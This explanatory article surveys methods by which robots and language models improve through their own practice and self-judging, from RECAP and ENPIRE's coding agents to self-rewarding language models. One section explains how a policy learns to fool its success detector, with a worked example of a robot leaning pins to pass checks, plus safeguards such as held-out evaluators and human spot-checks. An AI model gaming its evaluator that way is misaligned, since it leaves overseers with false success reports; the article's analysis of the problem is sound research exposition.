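Even in the T-shirt test, RECAP relied on people to judge each attempt and reset the scene afterwards. For laundry and boxes, the judges considered several aspects of quality, such as how neat a fold was or whether a box was damaged, and the team combined these into one success label.

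### Minutes of practice for the last millimetre

RECAP retrains a model with billions of parameters after each batch of attempts. If the robot does most of a task well and fails only at aligning a screw, retraining the whole model is a slow way to fix the problem. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) introduces RL tokens, a faster method for such cases.

The method first trains an extra network to compress the large model's internal representation of a scene into a short list of numbers, the RL token. A second network must reconstruct the original representation from the token, which forces the token to keep the important information. During practice, the large model stays fixed while two small networks, a critic and an actor, learn from the token. The critic estimates action values, and the actor adjusts the movement that the large model proposes.

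A penalty keeps the actor's movement close to the proposed one unless the critic predicts a clear gain. The actor could avoid the penalty by copying every proposal, so the proposal is sometimes hidden during training, and the actor has to choose a movement without it. The actor and critic are small networks, so they can update hundreds of times per second on the robot and learn from each attempt immediately.

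Physical Intelligence tested the method on driving a tiny screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in an Ethernet cable and a power cord. The method made the most precise stage of each task up to three times faster. Learning to plug in the Ethernet cable took two hours, of which 15 minutes was robot data and the rest was resets and other overhead.

The median length of an attempt at the Ethernet task fell from 228 control steps to 66. People controlling the robot remotely took a median of 146, and half of the trained policy's attempts were faster than any of the human demonstrations. So practice can make a robot faster than the people it learned from, at least on one short movement. Someone plugging in the cable by hand might still be faster than the robot.

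People can also step in to correct the robot during this training. *RL Token* (2026), the accompanying research paper, lists robot operators and an annotation team in its acknowledgements.

### When the robot keeps repeating itself

RECAP and RL tokens both start with a policy that already works fairly well, and neither searches widely for new ways to do a task. Amin and colleagues call RECAP's exploration relatively naive because new solutions come only from random variation in the policy and from human corrections.

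Random variation between a policy's attempts may give it little to learn from. *SIME* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025) tested a policy on a simulated task, running it ten times from each of 1,000 starting states. In about 91% of those states, the policy either succeeded every time or failed every time. A group-relative advantage would provide no training signal in those cases.

Adding random jitter to the robot's movements doesn't solve this. It makes each movement less precise without suggesting a different approach, and training on the resulting data lowered success from 65.8% to 59.1%. SIME adds the noise earlier, to the policy's internal description of what it observes:

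$$z = \psi(o) + \gamma(k)\,n$$

Here $\psi(o)$ is the normal description, $n$ is random noise, and $\gamma(k)$ controls how noisy the description the policy receives is at stage $k$ of generating a movement. The noise is strongest at the start, when the policy chooses an approach, and fades as the policy works out the details. The robot might therefore grasp a cup from the left instead of the right, but still close its gripper accurately.

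With this noise, the share of starting states with both successes and failures rose from about 9% to 56%. Average success fell by about 8 percentage points, but the share of states in which every attempt failed also fell, from 32% to 21%. Extra failures during practice are worthwhile if they lead to solutions the robot had never found.

SIME then keeps only successful attempts from starting states in which the robot succeeded less than half the time. On the simulated task, training on 40 such successes raised success from 65.8% to 72.9%. Training on all 310 successes gave 70.8%, and 40 chosen at random gave 67.2%. Over five rounds of practice, the policy with exploration kept improving, while the gains without exploration diminished.

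Jin and colleagues also trained a real robot to put one cup inside another. It succeeded in 34% of trials after training on 50 human demonstrations, and in 74% after they added 17 of its own successes. Adding the same number of successes collected without the exploration noise raised the rate to only 48%. The test used five attempts from each of ten starting states, so the true difference is uncertain, especially since such policies tend to repeat the same behaviour from the same state. SIME's selection method requires several attempts from the same starting state, so on a real robot the cups must be returned to the same positions before each attempt.

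### Choosing what to practise

The robot could avoid some of these resets by practising whichever task the current scene allows. If it has just put a cube in a bowl, it can practise taking the cube out. *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents FIND, a system built around this idea.

After each attempt, a language model that can interpret images looks at the scene and picks out the feasible tasks from a fixed list. FIND then chooses among them at random, favouring those the robot does badly. The weight of task $i$ is

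$$w_i = \max(\epsilon,\; 1-\hat p_i)$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the success rate over the last 20 attempts and $\epsilon$ is a small minimum that keeps well-learned tasks in the rotation. Suppose the robot can open a drawer 90% of the time, put a cube in a bowl 50% of the time and hang up a mug 20% of the time. If the scene allows all three, FIND picks them 7%, 36% and 57% of the time, respectively.

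FIND keeps the main vision-language-action model fixed and trains a small network to correct its movements. The robot uses a correction only if the critic predicts it will do sufficiently better than the original movement. The image-reading model also classifies each attempt as a success or failure, so nobody has to label attempts during training.

On eight tabletop tasks, the average success rate rose from 55% to 71.9%. People judged the test attempts, and the figures are averages over five separate training runs. Removing either the choice of weaker tasks or the check on corrections made the improvement much smaller.

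In one typical six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts, and someone had to rearrange the scene 30 times, or about once every 12 minutes. In 21 of those cases, the robot had dropped an object in a position it couldn't handle. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes.

The eight tasks form four reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer, so the method may not extend to tasks that can't be undone. FIND's weighting also relies on the robot having some ability at every task. If the robot never succeeds at a task, that task gets the highest weight, even though the robot may learn very little from repeated failures.

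### Robots that pool their experience

More robots can make more attempts in the same time, and a shared policy lets each robot benefit from what the others learn. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning while Deploying* with 16 two-armed robots and eight tasks. The tasks included restocking groceries and making tea, cocktails and fruit juice. Each attempt at making a drink took three to five minutes.

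The robots send their attempts, and any human corrections, to a central learner. The learner trains one policy on this new experience and earlier data, and regularly sends the updated policy back to the robots. RECAP, by contrast, collects a whole batch before retraining and produces a separate specialist for each task, a process Wang and colleagues criticise as slow.

The method's value function gives extra weight to the better movements recorded in each situation, instead of estimating the average outcome. If one robot brews tea well but spills it, and another brews it badly but pours it well, the method can learn brewing from the first and pouring from the second. Best-of-N selection can't combine attempts in this way.

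The critic also provides more detail than RECAP's positive or negative labels. It estimates how changing a movement would change its value, and training uses that estimate to adjust the policy. The critic may be wrong about movements the robots have never tried, so the update also keeps the policy close to a pre-trained one.

The shared policy reached an average success rate of 95%, with the largest gains on the long tasks. Wang and colleagues report that this usually took a few hours of real-world interaction. If that means three hours of clock time with all 16 robots working, the total is 48 robot hours.

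*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) extends the idea to 96 robots. Its method, Collective Experience Learning, starts with a policy that has already learned the task and updates it using the outcomes of the fleet's attempts. The method needs no new demonstrations or corrections once practice begins.

### Do the gains carry over, and what do they cost?

Most of the measured gains from practice are on tasks the robots had practised. Amin and colleagues tested each RECAP policy in the setting where they had collected its practice data. Fang and colleagues tested FIND on the same eight tasks it used for practice.

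Some evidence suggests that practice transfers to new objects within a task. The RECAP laundry policy trained on 11 types of clothing and then folded unfamiliar items in a new home for more than two hours, but this demonstration didn't compare it with the policy before practice. The grocery tasks in *Learning while Deploying* also involve many items, and one policy handles all eight tasks. But the policy's 95% average is for tasks the fleet trained on, so it doesn't show that practice at making tea helps with an unrelated task.

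Robots can improve with much less practice than the number of games AlphaGo Zero needed would suggest. The RECAP espresso policy improved after 843 attempts. If each attempt had lasted the full 200 seconds allowed in testing, the practice would have taken about 47 robot hours. By the same calculation, the two rounds of box assembly would have taken up to 320 robot hours. Each round of RECAP also used an average of about 200 hours of computing on an Nvidia H100, a chip for training AI models.

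| Example | Robot practice | Help during practice |
|---|---|---|
| RECAP, espresso | 843 attempts, about 47 robot hours at the test time limit | Success labels, corrections in 429 attempts, and resets |
| RL tokens, Ethernet cable | 15 minutes of data over two hours | Resets and optional corrections |
| FIND, eight tabletop tasks | 456 attempts over six hours | 30 rearrangements of the scene |
| *Learning while Deploying*, eight tasks | A few hours with 16 robots | Optional corrections |

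These numbers are small because the robots began with policies that already worked some of the time. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, they mainly became faster and more reliable at tasks people had shown them. FIND used 400 demonstrations before practice began, and RECAP's pre-training used tens of thousands of hours.

If a person has to judge every attempt and put the objects back, a fleet that makes ten times as many attempts needs ten times as much human work. FIND reduced both jobs by starting one task from the scene another had left and using a model to judge the results, so its learning depends on how often that model is right.

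## Can a robot judge its own attempts and revise its own training?

RECAP needed a person to mark each attempt as a success or a failure. Other researchers have automated this with a network that predicts how much of a task remains, a general-purpose model that watches a video of the attempt, or a short program that a coding agent writes for one task. A coding agent is a language model that can write and run software, so it can also reset the scene and rewrite the training code.

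### Counting the steps that remain

A recording of a person doing a task shows, at every moment, how many steps later the person finished. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, use this to train a judge without any extra labelling. From the same demonstrations, a network learns to imitate the person's movements and to predict the number of steps that remain, $d(o,g)$, given what the robot observes, $o$, and the goal, $g$. During practice, each movement earns a reward equal to the fall in that prediction:

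$$r_t = d(o_t,g) - d(o_{t+1},g)$$

Suppose a robot carries a peg towards a socket, and the predicted number of steps left falls from 12 to 11 and then 10. The robot then drops the peg, and the prediction jumps to 35. The rewards are +1, +1 and −25. Training uses REINFORCE, which weights each movement by the sum of the rewards that follow it, with each later reward counting 0.9 times as much as the one before. The first movement gets a weight of 1 + 0.9 − 0.81 × 25, or about −18. Training makes that movement less likely because it led towards the drop, even though it first looked like progress.

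Apart from the discount, the rewards add up to the total fall in predicted steps to go, so a robot gains nothing by pushing a block away and bringing it back. RECAP's value function also counts steps, but it learns from attempts labelled by people. The steps-to-go network learns only from demonstrations, so it estimates how long the demonstrators would have needed from a given scene. This steers the policy towards situations that the demonstrators handled well, but the network may misjudge a scene that no demonstrator got into.

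The same prediction serves as a success detector. An attempt counts as a success, and ends, once

$$d(o,g) \le s$$

where $s$ is a very small number of steps. Ghasemipour and colleagues found this more reliable than training the network to answer yes or no. A frozen copy of the network does the judging while another copy practises, so practice can't change the standard.

The main real-world test used robot arms that push coloured blocks around a table on instruction. One person watched three or four robots and stepped in when a block fell off a table or the blocks hadn't been reshuffled for several minutes. In about 20 hours of practice, success rose from about 63% to about 87%. A policy that began with a fifth of the available demonstrations and then practised ended far ahead of one that only imitated four-fifths of them. In a simulated version, adding 10% more robot time as practice raised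 success from 45% to 75%, while collecting eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60%.

The team then replaced the blocks with a plastic banana, which was in neither the policy's nor the judge's robot data. An inaccurate push makes a banana spin on the spot. After eight hours of practice on two robots, the policy had learned to push at the middle or the tips, and success had risen from 63% to 85%. The judge could evaluate attempts with the banana, probably because it began as a model trained on images and text from the web. In simulated block-pushing, a judge of the same design without that training led to little improvement when demonstrations were scarce.

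In a simulated insertion task, camera images alone weren't enough to judge an attempt because they didn't show whether the peg had reached the end of the socket, so the researchers had the simulator give a bonus reward when the peg was fully in. With this bonus, training on 5,000 demonstrations and 2,500 practice attempts worked better than training on 10,000 demonstrations. A real robot would need another sensor or a better camera angle to get the same information.

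Ghasemipour and colleagues also found that the success rate can fall if practice continues after the rate peaks, a pattern Gao and colleagues had measured with reward models. Ghasemipour and colleagues suspect over-optimisation but did not establish the cause. They also don't say whether people or the detector scored the real-world attempts. If the detector did, some of the reported gain could come from attempts that only looked finished.

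### A general model as referee

The steps-to-go judge needs demonstrations from the robot it will judge. Google DeepMind avoided this by using Gemini, its general-purpose model, as the judge, because it can read a task description and watch a video. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) tested the idea on an agent that plays 3D video games from the screen image, using a keyboard and mouse.

SIMA 2, a version of Gemini trained on gameplay, trains further on its own scored attempts. Given the current scene, one Gemini model sets a task that the agent can probably achieve. After the agent attempts it, another Gemini model scores the video from 0 to 100, using a rubric that covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it wasted effort. The team adjusted the rubric until the scores agreed with people's choices between pairs of recordings. A score of at least 50 counts as a success.

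The main test was in ASKA, a Viking survival game that the team had kept out of SIMA 2's training. On a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire, the agent at first succeeded at fewer than a quarter. After several rounds of practice, it succeeded at all of them, and its average score passed that of people with hours of experience in the game. But the same Gemini judge gave both the training and final scores, so the result doesn't show whether the agent got better at the game or just learned what Gemini rates highly.

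A different test gives better evidence. The team let Gemini choose the practice tasks, emphasising skills needed to advance in the game ASKA. The agent had trouble with the crafting menu, so Gemini concentrated on crafting tasks until the agent improved. Researchers then guided the agent by hand through the game's technology tree, the sequence of items players must make to unlock others. It got further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. The game's rules determine whether a player has built a shelter, so this gain doesn't depend on Gemini's judgement.

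The team also had the agent practise in Genie 3, a model that generates realistic scenes as the agent moves through them, with Gemini again doing the scoring. Practice in city scenes raised scores on nearly all the practised tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also raised scores on most tasks in natural landscapes, where the agent had not practised.

All of these worlds are virtual, but Gemini received only the video, not the game's internal variables, so the scoring problem is similar to a robot's. Other parts of the task are easier than in robotics, because a game can reload a saved position and failed attempts don't break anything. Games also mark many events with on-screen text, which a robot in a kitchen wouldn't have.

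### Coding agents that run the whole loop

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie et al., 2026) gives coding agents control of real robots. People take part mainly in the first of its two stages. A person records a few minutes of successful and failed attempts and specifies how accurate and fast the success check must be. The agent then writes the check as ordinary software. For inserting a pin into a hole, its program combines the camera's view of the pin, the depth of the gripper and an estimate of the force. For fastening a zip tie, the program checks two camera views to see whether the strap passes through the head, and returns a result within 150 milliseconds.

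The agent also writes a program that resets the scene. On tasks that need precision, this program takes the robot straight to the hardest part, for example by picking up a pin and holding it above the hole. The robot then spends its practice time on the insertion, but the success rate covers only that step.

In the second stage, the agents can't change the success check or the reset. They are told to reach 100% success over 50 consecutive episodes and can choose how. They read research papers, choose between imitation and reinforcement learning, edit the training code, run the result on the robot and study the logs. Nobody approves their individual commands, so the system relies on fixed limits on movement and grip force to keep the robot from damaging itself.

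The full system has eight stations, each with two robot arms, a computer and its own coding agent. The agents try different ideas in parallel and share their code through Git, a tool for tracking changes to software. On pin insertion, a penalty for straying from the demonstrated behaviour raised the team's average best success rate by 10.8 percentage points, the largest gain that Xiao and colleagues highlight. Later changes, such as using a different number of examples per training step, added about one point each.

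Besides pin insertion, the tasks were seating a graphics card in a motherboard, cutting a zip tie, and Push-T, in which the robot slides a T-shaped block into a target position. Xiao and colleagues measured how using more robots affected two of these tasks. The robot hours below are the number of stations multiplied by the time taken.

| Task | One station | Eight stations | Total robot hours |
|---|---|---|---|
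| Push-T | About 5 hours | About 2 hours | 5, rising to 16 |
| Pin insertion | More than 1.5 hours | About 40 minutes | At least 1.5, rising to about 5.3 |

Eight stations finished two to three times as fast as one but used roughly three times as many robot hours. In a larger team, each agent spent more time reading what the others had done and less time running its robot. The amount of text the agents processed also grew faster than the time they saved.

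The Push-T task shows how much harder real testing is than simulation. Xiao and colleagues compared three coding agents, running on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6. All three solved a simulated version by writing rules for seeing and pushing the block, but two failed on the real table. The researchers blame friction and robot behaviour that vary between trials and between machines. With that much variation, a better result may not mean the last code change helped.

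The failures came from rules used without a trained network. For the later tasks, the team encouraged agents to combine rules with training. The models are also older than GPT-6 Astra, which built the simulated scenes in *Real2Worlds2Real*, so a current agent might do better.

### What the 99% measures

The paper's headline result is a 99% success rate on difficult real tasks. A run counts as a success if the robot completes the task within eight retries, and the robot sees each failure before it tries again. The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* gives the figure as "up to 99 percent" and doesn't mention the retries.

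Succeeding within eight tries in 99% of runs is very different from succeeding at the first try in 99% of runs. If tries were independent, a policy that succeeded on only 44% of them would finish within eight tries in 99% of runs. The robot's tries are not independent, so its first-try rate could be higher or lower than 44%. Xiao and colleagues chose the measure because a useful robot has to recover from its mistakes. The measure makes sense for a pin that the robot can lift and try again, but it would be misleading for a task in which the first mistake ruins the object.

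The target of 50 successes in a row can also be met partly by luck. A policy with a true success rate of 97% passes a given series of 50 attempts about 22% of the time, and an agent that keeps testing gets many chances to pass.

### How a policy learns to fool its detector

A false positive is a failed attempt that the detector accepts as a success. False positives are dangerous when the detector regularly accepts the same kind of failure, because training then makes that failure more common.

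Suppose a robot inserts a pin carefully in 99% of its attempts, and this works 60% of the time. In the other 1%, it leaves the pin leaning against the rim, which never works but passes the detector 90% of the time. The detector makes no other mistakes. Each round, the policy is trained to imitate the attempts that passed, so the ratio of leaning to careful attempts grows by a factor of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5.

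| Rounds of training | Attempts that lean the pin | Success according to the detector | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 60% | 59% |
| 6 | 10% | 63% | 54% |
| 12 | 57% | 77% | 26% |
| 18 | 94% | 88% | 4% |

At the start, more than 98% of the attempts the detector accepts are real successes, so a test on early attempts would make it look excellent. The score then rises in every round while the robot gets worse.

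ENPIRE's main safeguard is a set of labelled examples that the agent can't train on, together with a ban on changing how the test measures accuracy. This protects against a check that works only on the examples it was built from. But people recorded the held-out examples before practice began, so they may not include a trick that the policy discovers later. Combining two camera views, or vision with force sensing, makes such tricks harder to find, because a failed attempt would have to look successful on every measurement at once.

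Requiring a success to last can also help rule out accidental ones. For its automatic tests in games, the SIMA Team began to require that the text announcing a success stay on the screen for several seconds. In ENPIRE's description, pin insertion similarly requires the pin to be fully inserted and held in place.

The strongest check is a final score from a source that had no part in training. ENPIRE had one in its simulated kitchen tests, where the simulator decided whether each task was complete. Xiao and colleagues also removed functions that would have let the agents' programs read the true positions of objects or start again after a mistake. They describe no comparable check for the real robots, such as having people re-score the final policies. In FIND, by contrast, people judged the test attempts.

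People can catch a growing error by checking a random sample of the attempts the robot accepts as successes. If 5% of the accepted attempts are really failures, a person who checks 59 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one. The sample has to come from the current policy, because new kinds of wrongly accepted failures appear as the policy changes. Checking 59 attempts after each round would still leave most of the labelling to the machine.

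### A better robot or a better way of improving?

ENPIRE's agents change the training code as well as the policy it produces. This raises the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which a system also gets better at improving itself. Two surveys from October 2026 describe what would count as evidence for this in robots.

Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, write the distinction as two updates:

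$$x_{t+1} = U_{\varphi_t}(x_t, D_t), \qquad \varphi_{t+1} = R(\varphi_t, x_t, D_t)$$

Here $x$ is the learner, which includes the robot's policy and skills, and $D$ is its experience. The improver $\varphi$ is everything that turns experience into a better learner, including the training code, the reward and the choice of practice tasks. $U$ is the update the improver makes to the learner, and $R$ is the process that revises the improver. In ordinary practice, $x$ changes and $\varphi$ stays the same. Improvement is recursive in mechanism if the system revises $\varphi$ and uses the revised version in later rounds, even if the revision is useless or harmful.

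To tell whether a revised improver is better than the original, researchers have to run both from the same starting point. Suppose the original takes a robot from 50% success to 70% in ten hours, and the revised one takes it from 70% to 80% in another ten. The second gain is smaller, but that may be because the remaining failures are harder to fix. If the revised improver takes a fresh copy of the 50% robot to 78% in ten hours, it is better than the original by eight points.

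Han and colleagues propose two versions of this test. Giving both improvers the same recorded experience shows which one uses it better. Letting each collect its own experience within the same budget also shows which one chooses better practice.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, use a stricter scale with six levels. At L0, the system keeps no changes of its own, or people still drive the process. The next four levels depend on what changes and on how far the benefit extends:

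| What the system changes | Gain on the same task | Gain across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the robot uses to act | L1 | L3 |
| Also how it improves | L2 | L4 |

L5 requires each revised improver to produce a better robot than the previous improver would have, from the same start, with the same budget and across several tasks. An evaluator that the system can't read, train on or change must measure the gain. Zhou and colleagues conclude that none of the work they surveyed demonstrates this.

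A robot's rating can depend on how the scale accounts for human help. Zhou and colleagues put a system at L0 if its lasting changes depend on people who label attempts or step in during practice. By that rule, RECAP belongs at L0, although it made robots much faster and more reliable. Han and colleagues record human help separately from the strength of the evidence, so a robot trained with RECAP could count as having made a lasting gain.

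The steps-to-go method and SIMA 2 both improve an agent's performance, but neither appears to improve how the agent learns. The steps-to-go method changes only the policy, while its reward, detector and update rule stay fixed. In SIMA 2, the task setter chooses new tasks as the agent's results change, but it appears to use the same procedure throughout. Han and colleagues point out that a fixed task generator can produce harder and harder tasks simply because its inputs change.

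ENPIRE comes closer, since its agents rewrite the training code and keep the versions that work. Zhou and colleagues count this code as part of the improver, but they note that the pin-insertion experiment trained and tested on the same task. The 10.8-point gain from the penalty on straying is also inconclusive. The agents were allowed to reuse trained networks and data from earlier ideas, which may partly explain why a later version of the code did better.

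In one ENPIRE experiment, agents did pass on knowledge about how to improve from one task to another. After pin insertion, they wrote a summary of what had worked. New agents received this summary, without the old data or networks, and then reached a high success rate at inserting a graphics card. However, the paper reports no matched group of agents that started without the summary. Zhou and colleagues also count tasks as different only if they need different sequences of skills. These two may not qualify, since both may amount to grasping a part and pushing it in.

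Eureka uses a language model to write and revise the reward for each of 29 tasks. This changes the improver, but Eureka tests each policy on the same task its reward was written for. ASPIRE builds a library of skills from short simulated tasks and applies it to longer tasks that combine the short ones. This is a gain across tasks, but the robot's coding agent uses the library to carry out the task, so Zhou and colleagues count the library as part of the learner.

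The verdict therefore looks right for the systems whose tests the surveys describe in detail. It reflects missing comparisons more than failed ones, because few teams have tried to measure an improver separately from the robot it trains. Doing so also takes many trials: to distinguish a policy with 85% success from one with 80%, researchers would need about 460 trials of each for the gap to reach two standard errors. They would also have to repeat the training several times to rule out a lucky run.

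A fleet like ENPIRE's could do this in a reasonable time. Four stations could train fresh policies with the original code while four others used the revised code for the same number of robot hours. If a trial and its reset took one minute, the eight stations would need about two hours to run the 920 test trials for one pair of policies. The trials would have to be scored by people or by sensors that the agents had never been able to access.

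## Can a language model improve by judging its own answers?

Unlike a robot, a language model can easily restart and repeat an attempt, so it mainly lacks a score for its attempts. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator* (Zhang and Parkes, 2023) proposes using the model's own reasoning in place of AlphaZero's search.

### Learning to do in one step what used to take many

Language models can often solve problems through chain-of-thought reasoning, which means writing out the steps, that they would get wrong if they answered directly. Zhang and Parkes use this reasoning as the expert in expert iteration. They have the model solve a problem step by step, then train it to give the same answer directly. The improved model can then reason through a harder problem.

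Their system, SECToR, does this for addition. It starts from ByT5, a small language model with 582 million parameters, which got only 4% of one-digit sums right before this training. The researchers trained it on correct examples with up to six digits, in two forms. In fast addition, the model gives the answer immediately. In slow addition, it adds the last digits and writes down the shorter problem that remains. For 141 + 123, it adds 1 + 3 to get 4 and leaves 14 + 12 to solve.

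From seven digits on, the model generated its own training examples. The slow step is the same at any length, so a model that had learned it on six digits could almost always do it on seven. Fast addition didn't carry over in this way, so SECToR needed another source of reliable seven-digit answers:

1. The model takes one slow step and then guesses the rest of the sum. It also guesses after two, three, four and five slow steps, which gives five answers to the original problem.
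2. The most common answer wins.
3. The model does the same for the two numbers in reverse order. If the answers to $a+b$ and $b+a$ differ, SECToR discards the problem.

If each guess is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority vote of five guesses is right 94% of the time. If two such votes agree, the chance that both are wrong is at most 0.4%. Real guesses share some steps, so their errors are not fully independent, but a mistake in the fourth step can't affect the first three guesses.

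These checks matter because a model that trains on wrong sums will produce more of them in the next round. Zhang and Parkes call this error avalanching and say it had ended earlier attempts at self-training within a few rounds. SECToR completed 22 rounds, from seven digits to 28, but failed the one for 29. The final model could add 29-digit numbers directly with at least 98% accuracy. Its accuracy was 88% at 30 digits, 52% at 32 and zero from 35 on. A model about half the size went from eight digits to 24.

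The researchers supplied no correct examples longer than six digits, so the model learned longer sums only from its own filtered answers. But they chose how to break up each problem and which length came next, and they knew that the order of the numbers shouldn't matter. SECToR also moved on to a new length only after the model passed a test on the current one. It isn't clear whether that test used true sums. If it did, exact arithmetic determined when the model moved on, although it didn't provide the training examples.

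It is hard to think of a similar check for an essay, because the order of two arguments, unlike the order of two numbers in a sum, may affect how convincing they are.

Reasoning can act as a policy improvement operator outside arithmetic too, according to a theorem in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025). In its setting, a policy can take an action in the world or a "thought action", which changes only its internal state, from $\tau$ to $\tau'$. If a policy improvement step chooses the thought in situation $s$, then

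$$v_\pi(s,\tau') > v_\pi(s,\tau)$$

so the old policy expects more reward after the thought than before it. A second thought chosen in the same way raises the expected reward again. No lookahead is involved. But the improvement step chooses thoughts by their action values, and those depend on rewards. The theorem helps explain how training with a reward can produce useful reasoning, not how a model could do without one.

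### Grading its own answers

SECToR can hold a vote because two correct answers to a sum are always identical. Two good answers to an open-ended request may have hardly a sentence in common, so the model has to judge their quality. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, use one model as both writer and judge:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new requests.
2. The model in training writes four responses to each request.
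3. The same model scores every response from 0 to 5, with a point for each of five criteria, such as relevance and clarity. It does this three times and takes the average.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a pair. Training raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one, with a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

The team started with Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, and trained it on 3,200 responses written by people and 1,630 examples of judging that agreed with human rankings. They then trained it for two more rounds in which it judged its own responses. On a standard set of requests, the model's responses beat those of GPT-4 Turbo 9.9% of the time before these two rounds, 15.4% after the first and 20.4% after the second. The model's judging also improved, with its scores agreeing more closely with human rankings.

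GPT-4 judged the comparisons, so part of the gain may reflect its preferences. Training also wasn't fully self-contained, because the team used another company's model, Claude 2, to decide when to stop training in each round. The method didn't improve mathematics or logical reasoning, which Yuan and colleagues take as a sign that it mainly helps a model make better use of its existing knowledge.

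### Searching through text

Self-Rewarding training compares only finished responses. A tree search could compare unfinished ones and drop a bad line of argument early, as AlphaGo Zero drops a bad move. This requires scoring partial answers, and no rule provides those scores. The tree is also far larger than in Go, because a language model typically chooses among tens of thousands of word fragments, hundreds of times per answer. The search therefore depends on a critic, a model trained to estimate how good a partial text is.

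*Toward Self-Improvement of LLMs via Imagination, Searching, and Criticizing* (2024) presents AlphaLLM, which uses an AlphaGo-style loop. One component writes new prompts, since there is no self-play to supply new positions. A Monte Carlo tree search adapted to language and guided by critics then looks for better answers, and the model trains on the results.

The critic needs training data, and *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search* (2025) describes a way to get it without true rewards, called self-taught lookahead. Suppose a program is looking for a product on a shop's website, and the critic rates the current page at 0.4. The page links to others that the critic rates at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. The program could follow the best link, so the current page should also be worth about 0.8, and the critic can train towards that number. A search guided by a critic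 trained this way performed 20% better than earlier tree search with language models, at a thirty-seventh of the cost.

The website supplies real information, because it determines which page each link opens. But nothing checks the critic's ratings at the end of the lookahead. If the critic overrates pages with a large discount banner, training passes the mistake back to every page that links to one. AlphaGo Zero corrected such errors with the results of finished games.

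Language models are usually trained by the method Karpathy described in his review of 2025, in which the model writes out its reasoning and gets a reward for the finished attempt. Tree search has not become standard, likely for several reasons. A search favours whatever the critic overrates. The critic is also another large network to train, and the search has to run it at many points in every answer. Long reasoning provides some of the benefits of search while needing a score only at the end, because a model can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again within a single text.

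### The gap between judging and answering

A model can learn from its own verdicts only if it recognises good answers more reliably than it produces them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation-verification gap:

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

$J(f)$ is the average true quality of model $f$'s answers. $\hat u_g$ is the score that a judge $g$ assigns, and $w$ turns that score into a weight, for example 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones. With these weights, the gap is the average true quality of the accepted answers minus that of all answers. When the model judges itself, $g = f$. If the trained model imitates the accepted answers perfectly, its average quality rises by exactly the gap.

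Suppose a model answers 30% of questions correctly, and its judge accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 24 right and 21 wrong, so 53% of the accepted answers are right, 23 percentage points more than in the full set. The results of later rounds depend on which mistakes the judge makes.

| Rounds of training | Judge errs at random | Same wrong answers always pass | Same wrong answers always pass, same right answers always fail |
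|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| 2 | 75% | 48% | 53% |
| 3 | 89% | 42% | 53% |

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the model trains on the accepted answers. If the judge's errors are random, each round multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by 0.8/0.3, and the model soon gets nearly everything right.

Now suppose the judge always accepts the same 30% of wrong answers and rejects the rest. After one round, the only wrong answers left are ones it always accepts. It still rejects a fifth of the right answers, so accuracy then falls, and by the sixth round it is 27%, lower than at the start. If the judge also rejects the same right answers every time, it accepts everything left after one round. The gap is then zero, and training has no further effect.

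Consistent mistakes are a serious risk when the same network writes and judges the answers, because a network that has learned a false date will write it and then judge it correct.

Song and colleagues measured the gap for several families of models, using 128 answers per question. They used the known answers only to measure quality, not to choose among the model's answers. On school mathematics, small models such as Llama 2 7B had a positive gap with almost none of the judging methods. With a stable judging method, larger models could remove a greater share of their errors, and this share grew steadily with training computation.

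The benefit of filtering also depended on the task. On trivia questions, Qwen-2 72B was right 41% of the time, and filtering its answers changed that by less than one point. Checking a fact from memory takes the same knowledge as recalling it. The same model solved about 9% of small sudoku puzzles, but 26% of the solutions it accepted were right. Smaller models gained nothing on sudoku because they couldn't carry out the check, even though a finished puzzle is easy to check in principle.

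Different ways of asking the model to judge an answer led to different mistakes. For Qwen-2 1.5B, one method alone gave a gap of 5.3 points and another gave 2.8, while keeping only the answers that both accepted gave 7.7. Combining methods takes little extra effort and reduces the number of wrong answers that always pass.

### What sharpening proves

If nothing comes in from outside, where does the improvement come from? Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, start from a limit known as the data-processing inequality. Let $W$ stand for the facts about the world, $M$ for a model, and $M'$ for a model trained only on what $M$ produces. Then

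$$I(W;M') \le I(W;M)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. Self-training can't add facts. It can make knowledge that is already in the model easier to get out, and Huang and colleagues call this sharpening.

A program that picks a language model's most likely word at each step can miss the model's most probable complete answer. Suppose a model begins its reply with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time. After "Yes", it chooses evenly among three continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 20%. After "No", it continues in the same way 90% of the time, so that complete answer has a probability of 36%. The program will start with "Yes" and miss the 36% answer, even though that answer is the most probable.

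Sharpening moves probability towards the answers with the highest self-reward, a score that the model computes from its own outputs. The theory uses the simplest such score, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole answer. Reinforcement learning on this score, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the original model, leads to

$$\pi_\beta(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)^{1+1/\beta}$$

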